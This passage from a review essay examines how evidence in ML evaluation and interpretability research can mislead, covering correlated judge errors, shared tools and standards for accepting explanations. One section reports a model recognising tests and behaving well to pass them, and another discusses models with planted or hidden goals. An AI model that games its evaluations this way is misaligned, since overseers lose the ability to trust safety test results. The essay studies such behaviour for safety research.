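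They then used the best model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. To see why, suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a more accurate model gets right every question that a less accurate one does. Suppose also that when the judge and another model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time.

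| Model's true score | Right answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| 80 | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| 90 | 80 | 6 | 86 |

The judge overrates the weakest model by 12 points. When a model improves from 80 to 90, its judged score falls by 6 points, because the questions it newly gets right are ones the judge gets wrong. If the developer's training made a model better than the judge, all four benchmarks could show a decline. Giving the judge a trusted answer key would largely avoid this problem.

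Agreement above 33 percent doesn't prove that models share a weakness peculiar to them, because some wrong options are likely to tempt anyone who doesn't know the answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options are. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted. But the paper's measure also counts failures on the same questions, so some of the excess may come from questions that are hard for every model.

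### Does a panel of judges help?

Evaluators often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth about 1.4. The three large models were still much more accurate, and their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time. What their agreement can't do is count as three separate confirmations.

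In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1 percent). If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In about half of these cases, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there. Evaluations that used a panel like this would all be skewed in the same direction.

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different model families makes their errors less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern on one dataset and the reverse on another.

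In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They split each error into a part that recurs each time the model answers the same question and a part that varies between attempts. The recurring part accounted for a median of 90.6 percent of the variance in error, so averaging 30 attempts by one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7 percent.

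The repeated errors were also similar across models. Their average correlation was 0.833 for pairs from the same family and 0.825 for pairs from different families, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The correlation was higher for pairs from the same generation than for other pairs (0.871 against 0.824, p = 0.02), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflated all these correlations, though measures less sensitive to such answers still gave correlations around 0.65.

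Fortuna and Bertalanič don't know why the models share these errors. The cause could be similar training text, misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key. Removing the 29 questions with the most suspicious answers reduced the models' shared error by only 5.3 percent, so the key is unlikely to be the main cause.

It may be better to choose judges by how they behave. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of models' responses to open-ended prompts to measure the structure they shared beyond using the same characters. Pairs with less shared structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22, and nobody has shown that choosing judges this way makes a panel more accurate.

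Shared base models can cause a similar problem outside judging. If several studies fine-tune the same model, a quirk of its pre-training can make an effect look general, as happened when studies of random rewards relied on Qwen. The explanation then usually seems to apply more widely than it does. Repeating the study on another model family is a good test of this, even if the two families share many errors.

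### Tools for looking inside models

Interpretability studies often reuse a published sparse autoencoder because training one takes a lot of compute. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. If it fails to reproduce part of a mechanism, every study that relies on it may miss that part. It may also merge two things into one feature, such as calculating an answer and stating it. Researchers in several studies could then conclude that a "calculation feature" drives mathematical ability when only stating the answer matters. Intervening on the original activations, without the autoencoder, would help reveal either fault.

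A bug in a shared patching library can also make components seem more or less important than they are. If the library copies activations onto the wrong words, as happened in Eftekharizadeh's first patching experiment, it disrupts the model and many components will seem to matter. If it fails to change the activations at all, every component will seem irrelevant. Default settings can affect results even when the code has no bugs, since Miller and colleagues found that the choice of replacement value could greatly change a circuit's faithfulness. Researchers can catch some of these faults by running the library on a small network whose algorithm they already know.

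Internal experiments also depend on ordinary evaluation tools. When Fortuna and Bertalanič skipped a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, error fell by about 11 percent in all five runs. But they had scored those runs with an early parser that misread some numbers in scientific notation, so the parser could have skewed all five results in the same way. They therefore describe the result as a candidate for further study.

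The same parser caused more lasting damage in an experiment where models read one another's estimates and revised their own. Correcting the parser afterwards could fix the scores, but it couldn't change what the models had already read. In 32.6 percent of the teams that mixed different models, at least one model was shown a number that its teammate hadn't written. Across all the mixed teams, discussion seemed to make estimates worse by 0.088 orders of magnitude. Without the affected teams, the change was 0.012, which was indistinguishable from zero.

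### A worked dependency table

Suppose three studies support the claim that worked solutions give models a general method for solving mathematics problems. Study A trains a model with and without worked solutions and finds that the solutions raise its score. Study B changes the numbers in the problems and finds that the gain remains. Study C trains a different model in the same way and finds that ablating certain attention heads removes the gain.

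| Component | Study A | Study B | Study C | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | A and B |
| Worked solutions | Set 1 | Set 1 | Set 2 | A and B |
| Test problems | MATH500 | Newly generated | AIME 2025 | None |
| Harness | Harness 1 | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | A and B |
| Prompt template | Chat template | Chat template | Bare question | A and B |
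| Answer parser | Number after "Final answer:" | Number after "Final answer:" | Number after "Final answer:" | A, B and C |
| Judge model | None | Checks the new problems | None | None |
| Interpretability tool | None | None | Patching library | None |

All three studies use the same parsing rule across two harnesses. If both sets of worked solutions end with "Final answer:" and a number, the training may have taught the models only to write the phrase that the parser needs. This would raise the score in Study A, and the gain would persist with the new numbers in Study B. It would also explain the result of Study C if the ablated heads help to write the phrase.

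The best substitution is therefore a new parser that recognises correct answers in any format and that people have checked on a sample of outputs. Study C already uses a different base model, and Study B already uses new problems, so changing the model or the problems again would do less to rule out the main rival explanation. Replacing the patching library would test only Study C.

Suppose Study A reported an increase from 50 to 62 percent. If the training taught only the phrase, the new parser should raise the control model's score to about 62 and leave the retrained model's score almost unchanged. If the training taught a method, most of the 12-point gap should remain. The researchers should also rescore Studies B and C with the new parser, and check whether the ablated model in Study C still reaches correct answers without writing the phrase. They can do this without rerunning the models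 if they saved the full outputs as well as the scores.

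## Which standards have been proposed for accepting an explanation?

Even with a sound parser and fresh test problems, researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept an explanation. In 2025 and 2026 several groups proposed standards, mostly for explanations of what happens inside a model. Some specify what researchers should report, and others the tests that an explanation has to pass. A rival view is that explanations should be judged by their usefulness.

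We can compare the standards by applying each one to a modest claim from Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, that the attention head L9H9, one of the name movers, copies the name. The evidence came from the name movers' effect on the output, their weights, and altering the signals that direct them. But the model does the task almost as well without the name movers, because other heads take over.

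### Stating what the experiment estimated

Joshi and colleagues want every claim to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could calculate it exactly. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that count as tests. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence doesn't distinguish.

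Suppose a researcher patches a set of components *S* and the model's behaviour changes. As in the refusal example, this shows only that the edit changes the output on average. A researcher who calls *S* "the mechanism" also claims that, on a particular prompt, the output would have been different without *S*, and that no other components could have produced the same output. Joshi and colleagues would reject both claims without further evidence.

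Whether the claim about L9H9 is true for a particular prompt depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Removing L9H9's output takes away much of the support for the right name if the later heads keep their normal values, but if those heads can change in response, they make up for most of the loss.

The same standard works for origin explanations. The developer who added worked solutions could define the estimand as the average change in score on new mathematics problems, and the intervention as retraining with the solutions instead of irrelevant text. "The solutions taught algebra" and "the solutions taught a layout for answers" would then belong to the same equivalence class, because that experiment can't separate them. But researchers can list only the rival explanations they have thought of. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in a tiny network, but nobody can do that for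 a language model.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a practice from economics. An economist who claims a causal effect normally states the assumptions under which the data reveal that effect. Lin and Liu ask interpretability researchers to do five similar things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
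2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show what happens if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

They would reject a causal claim supported only by a good score for faithfulness or interchange intervention accuracy, because such a score doesn't test the assumptions behind the claim. Their main example is a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, in which patching along the expected direction in a model's activations changed the model's behaviour as predicted, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

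Lin and Liu's audit had two main rounds, so summaries differ on whether it covered 10 papers or 30. In one round, a single coder assessed 10 papers chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so partly.

In the other round, two coders assessed 30 papers and again recorded no such section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found one in the main text. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes from ten papers, which were not a random sample. Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 relied on a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

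Lin and Liu apply their rules to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They list the assumption that the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task. Wang and colleagues' own search had already found large gaps, so anyone writing a disclosure section would have to report that this assumption fails. The claim about L9H9 can hold without it, since a head can copy names even if other heads do too, but the claim does depend on another assumption, that patching doesn't switch on a route that is dormant in normal use. Lin and Liu unfairly criticise the original study for not engaging with that concern, which by their own account Makelov and colleagues raised later.

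Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure sections could become boilerplate. Researchers can also avoid the rules by leaving out causal language, but this helps only if readers stop drawing causal conclusions.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

*Interpretive Validity* (2026), a specification with no named author, describes the last of five types of validity in a framework for judging claims about mechanisms. It applies after the other four have established that the mechanism is real, general, coherent and well measured. Researchers must declare which of Marr's levels a claim concerns and provide the right kind of evidence for that level. Their weight analysis, interventions and analysis of representations must support the same explanation. They must also test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, and claim no more than their weakest evidence supports.

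The specification uses L9H9 as its example, and adds evidence one step at a time.

| Evidence | Most that a researcher may claim |
|---|---|
| Ablation shows that the head is necessary | It is causally necessary for the task |
| The weights also have a copying pattern | It carries out a copying operation |
| Swapping values also matches a stated algorithm | It carries out the name-moving step of that algorithm |
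| Behaviour also matches across model designs | It solves the problem of identifying the indirect object |

L9H9 has trouble with the necessity test in the first row because backup heads can compensate when it is removed, so the head's direct effect on the output would be a better starting point. The order of the rows is also questionable, because we can establish from behaviour alone that a model solves a problem before we know its algorithm. But the table correctly separates evidence that a head copies from evidence that copying is a step in a particular procedure.

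*Interpretive Validity* also requires researchers to report how many circuits score about as well as the proposed one. It says that no published paper does this, but that overlooks Méloux and colleagues' counts for small networks. For language models, it is more realistic to require researchers to test one serious alternative.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts singing, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so its effect does not reliably show what the region normally does.

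Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating the operation it performs and predicting which quantities an intervention should and should not change. If attention head L9H9 copies names, forcing it to attend to "John" should make "John" more likely even when "Mary" is correct, while the total probability of names should stay about the same. If the head instead made names in general more likely, the second prediction would probably fail.

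### Virtues and predictions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It must concern the network itself rather than the system around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace the causes step by step, and make testable predictions. They wouldn't count a grouping of similar activations as a mechanistic explanation, even if it predicted the output well, because it doesn't trace any causes.

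When several explanations are valid, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their virtues. They give most weight to simplicity, success on data that were unavailable when someone proposed the explanation, and being hard to vary. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit would raise

log(probability of the data given *E*) − complexity of *E*

If we measure complexity in bits and use base-2 logarithms, an exception that takes 10 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. A researcher who keeps adding exceptions to "L9H9 copies names" will soon fail this test unless each one makes the data much more probable.

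Another of their virtues, co-explanation, is how well an explanation accounts for several results together, beyond how well it accounts for each one:

log[probability of all the results given *E* ÷ product of their separate probabilities given *E*]

This is the logarithm of the quantity Dethier calls *S*, calculated assuming that *E* is true. Dethier's formula also shows why a high value isn't enough: a shared fault can link the results just as closely, so we have to compare the two values.

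By these criteria, circuit explanations do well on accuracy and testability but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study one task at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs more highly. Wu and colleagues used this method to calculate a guaranteed accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. Possible measures include the number of parts, the length of a description and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and each can favour a different explanation. The virtues are therefore more useful for choosing between two explanations than for deciding whether to accept one.

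In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) require claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a model that translates English into Spanish. In its training data, all the doctors are male and the only male people are doctors. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. It might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Both interpretations fit all the training data, but they lead to different predictions for a sentence with a female doctor.

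Lee and colleagues would reject an interpretation that fails on new kinds of text. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found in a model's activations on chats, but that didn't carry over to web text. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three requirements. Only probes clearly pass for reproducibility, but reproducibility alone is weak support. The probes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also worked on BERT models with random weights, so a reproducible result may have nothing to do with what a model learned.

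### A test that the explanation cannot shape

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, describe a model's activations in ordinary English. One adapted copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second adapted copy estimates the activation from that description. Training rewards the first copy when the estimate is close to the original activation.

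Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this reward tests the wrong thing. Suppose an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and as being the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second part, which is the explanation, could be false without lowering the score.

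The Anthropic researchers had deleted individual claims from such descriptions to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage, followed by false claims on a related topic and then unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right topic rather than truth. That is plausible, but the trends were noisy, and the claims were all about the input text, not about what an activation does.

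Their main condition is independence, which means that an explanation must be tested against something it can't influence. Their example is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first identifies Texas. When the experimenters replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", that would have counted against the explanation, however well it was phrased.

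Šekrst and Geld suggest a version for natural language autoencoders that takes fewer resources. A researcher edits part of a description, rebuilds the activation, and adds the resulting change to the model's activations. The Anthropic researchers did this with a rhyme that Claude seemed to be planning. After they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

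In another experiment, Šekrst and Geld themselves point out a weakness in this check. The change carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to an instruction in the prompt. Passing the check shows that the activation can push the output in that direction, but not that the original description was right.

### Is usefulness enough?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why its interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks a practical goal and a proxy task that can be measured on current models and should track progress towards the goal. It also wants to judge ambitious attempts at reverse-engineering by their results on tasks.

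Its best example comes from Anthropic, whose usual tests for misaligned behaviour found a rate of zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers then subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the activations that they had linked to recognising a test, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had obtained the vector from a single pair of prompts and only partly understood what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

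This is impressive, but interfering with a model can also make it misbehave for other reasons. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. A specificity control, such as subtracting other vectors of the same size, would help show how much of the 8 percent came from removing the model's awareness of the test.

The team's own history also supports this view. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations, and learned little about whether they were useful. It had also predicted that probes built on them would work better on new kinds of data, but tests mostly showed otherwise. The work would have kept passing a standard based only on reconstruction.

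The pragmatic view is stricter than "whatever works". A proxy task can be a prediction that follows from an explanation, or a game in which some researchers hide a goal in a model and others try to find it. Google DeepMind also warns against optimising too hard for the proxy. For example, a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly admit to lying. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, endorses the new direction and identifies this as the main risk. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) similarly judge findings by whether they lead to concrete decisions outside interpretability research. Two of them, Barez and Isabelle Lee, also worked on *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, so the supporters of usefulness and of scientific standards overlap.

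Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy may not transfer to new conditions. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rewords the question, steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and sparse-autoencoder probes that fail on new data. Google DeepMind uses results like the last one to argue that tasks expose bad assumptions. Joshi and colleagues conclude from the probe failure that the original data did not determine which features would carry over, and that stating the assumptions would have made the failure predictable.

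The evidence fits Google DeepMind's lesson better, since its researchers expected the opposite result until they ran the tests. But a test can expose a failure only under conditions that someone can try, and Google DeepMind's goal is to evaluate future models, which nobody can test yet. To expect a steering vector to work on those models, we need some reason to think they will recognise tests in a similar way, and that reason would itself be an explanation of the current result.

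### One claim under eight standards

Only Lin and Liu and *Interpretive Validity* apply their standards to this circuit. The other verdicts in the table are inferences from the published criteria.

| Standard | Verdict on "L9H9 copies the name" | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Accept as an average effect on the sentences tested | Saying "the head that copies the name" |
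| Lin and Liu | Incomplete until the assumptions are listed | A test for dormant routes |
| *Interpretive Validity* | Accept "carries out a copying operation", if direct effect can replace necessity | Swapping values, to support a claim about the algorithm |
| Hu and colleagues | Relevance established, copying role well supported | Failure of the prediction about "John" |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Valid as one step in a longer causal chain | A simpler rival that fits as well |
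| Lee and colleagues | Falsifiable, but needs more testing on new kinds of sentence | Failure on unfamiliar names or sentences |
| Šekrst and Geld | Accept, because the weights and outputs don't depend on the description | Support only from how well the description identifies the head |
| Google DeepMind | No verdict without a task | Success at predicting or changing the model's answers |

The claim does not fail any of the standards outright, largely because it covers only one operation by one head and leaves open whether other heads do the same thing. The claim "L9H9 is the reason GPT-2 small gets the name right" would fail under Joshi and colleagues' standard and *Interpretive Validity* because of the backup heads. A claim that L9H9 determines who received the drink would need evidence that the head does more than copy whatever name other heads direct it to.

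The standards differ mainly in what an explanation still needs before it is accepted. Lin and Liu would delay accepting a claim that was poorly reported, even if every experiment were sound. Google DeepMind would wait until the claim had been used on a task, however well the paper reported it. A researcher could satisfy both by listing the claim's assumptions and then using it to predict the model's errors.

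### Fixing the analysis in advance

Interpretability researchers often search many components and report the ones that look interesting. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, about seven would pass even if none had the property being tested. Luck is unlikely to explain the result for L9H9, a name mover, because the name movers copy names far more reliably than an average head. Smaller differences, such as those in Eftekharizadeh's experiments, are much easier to produce by searching.

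One protection is to register the hypothesis, the measure and the criterion for success before seeing the results. Without the limit that Eftekharizadeh set in advance, for example, the comparison with a random direction would have been enough to claim success. Lin and Liu let researchers support an assumption by saying what finding would count against it, but don't ask them to do this before the experiment. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) comes closer to registration in advance, with prospective validation as the last of its five tiers.

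Strict registration fits badly with exploratory work, where researchers look at early results, change the prompts and hunt for counterexamples. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes statistical methods that are meant to remain valid when researchers monitor the results and adapt the sampling as they go. It treats each trial as a random choice of input and intervention that produces a score within fixed limits, and estimates the average score. Researchers still have to decide what the score measures, since someone who keeps changing the question can still find one with a favorable answer. A simple compromise is to explore freely on half of the prompts, write down the claim, and test it once on the other half.

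### What counts as replication

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) argues that reviewers should run research as well as read about it. It presents a system of AI agents that evaluated 30 interpretability projects carried out by humans and AI agents. The system checks whether the results can be replicated and whether they match the written conclusions.

Rerunning the original code can reveal that a paper misreports its own results, but a bug in the code will produce the same error. Writing new code from the paper's description is a better check on the tools. If AI agents do both the original work and the replication, they may make the same mistakes, as the models in Kim and colleagues' study did.

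Replication in another model tests a broader claim than one about a single model. Barez and colleagues include stability across random seeds, settings and rewordings among their criteria for interpretability methods. What should stay stable depends on the explanation. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes while the heads that carried it out changed. If another model has no copying head in the position of L9H9, that would count against a claim that all such models use the same head, but not against the claim about GPT-2 small.

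### Cost and what depends on the explanation

The requirements differ greatly in how much work they take. Listing assumptions takes a few pages. Tracing how Claude Haiku 3.5 reached "Austin" on one prompt took a lot of human effort and the computation to train a more readable substitute for the model. Šekrst and Geld therefore propose intervention checks on only a sample of explanations.

Another proposal is that the standard should rise with the harm that acting on a wrong explanation could cause. For exploratory work, it would be enough to report an error rate and clearly separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains it. In a safety audit, the explanatory part would have to pass an intervention check before being recorded.

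A simple calculation supports the general idea. Suppose acting on an explanation brings a gain *G* if it is right and a loss *L* if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that it is right exceeds

*L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

The threshold is 33 percent if the loss is half the gain, and 80 percent if the loss is four times the gain. In the earlier example, four benchmark gains that might share a fault left the developer 50 percent confident that worked solutions were responsible. That would justify buying a small extra batch of worked solutions at the 33 percent threshold, but not rebuilding the whole training set around them at the 80 percent threshold. The gain on newly written problems raised the probability to 90 percent, which would justify both.

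High stakes don't always call for stronger evidence, however. Suppose a description of a model's activations suggests that the model is hiding a goal. Ignoring a correct warning could be far worse than delaying the release needlessly, so even a low probability that the model has a hidden goal may be enough to justify a delay. It would not be enough to justify stating in the audit that the model has one.

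Independent checks are also hardest to find in such cases. Researchers can plant a goal in a test model and see whether a method detects it, but with a model in public use they have no known goal to check the method against. If no explanation can meet the required standard, the developer can still restrict what the model can access, because doing so doesn't require knowing why the model behaves as it does.
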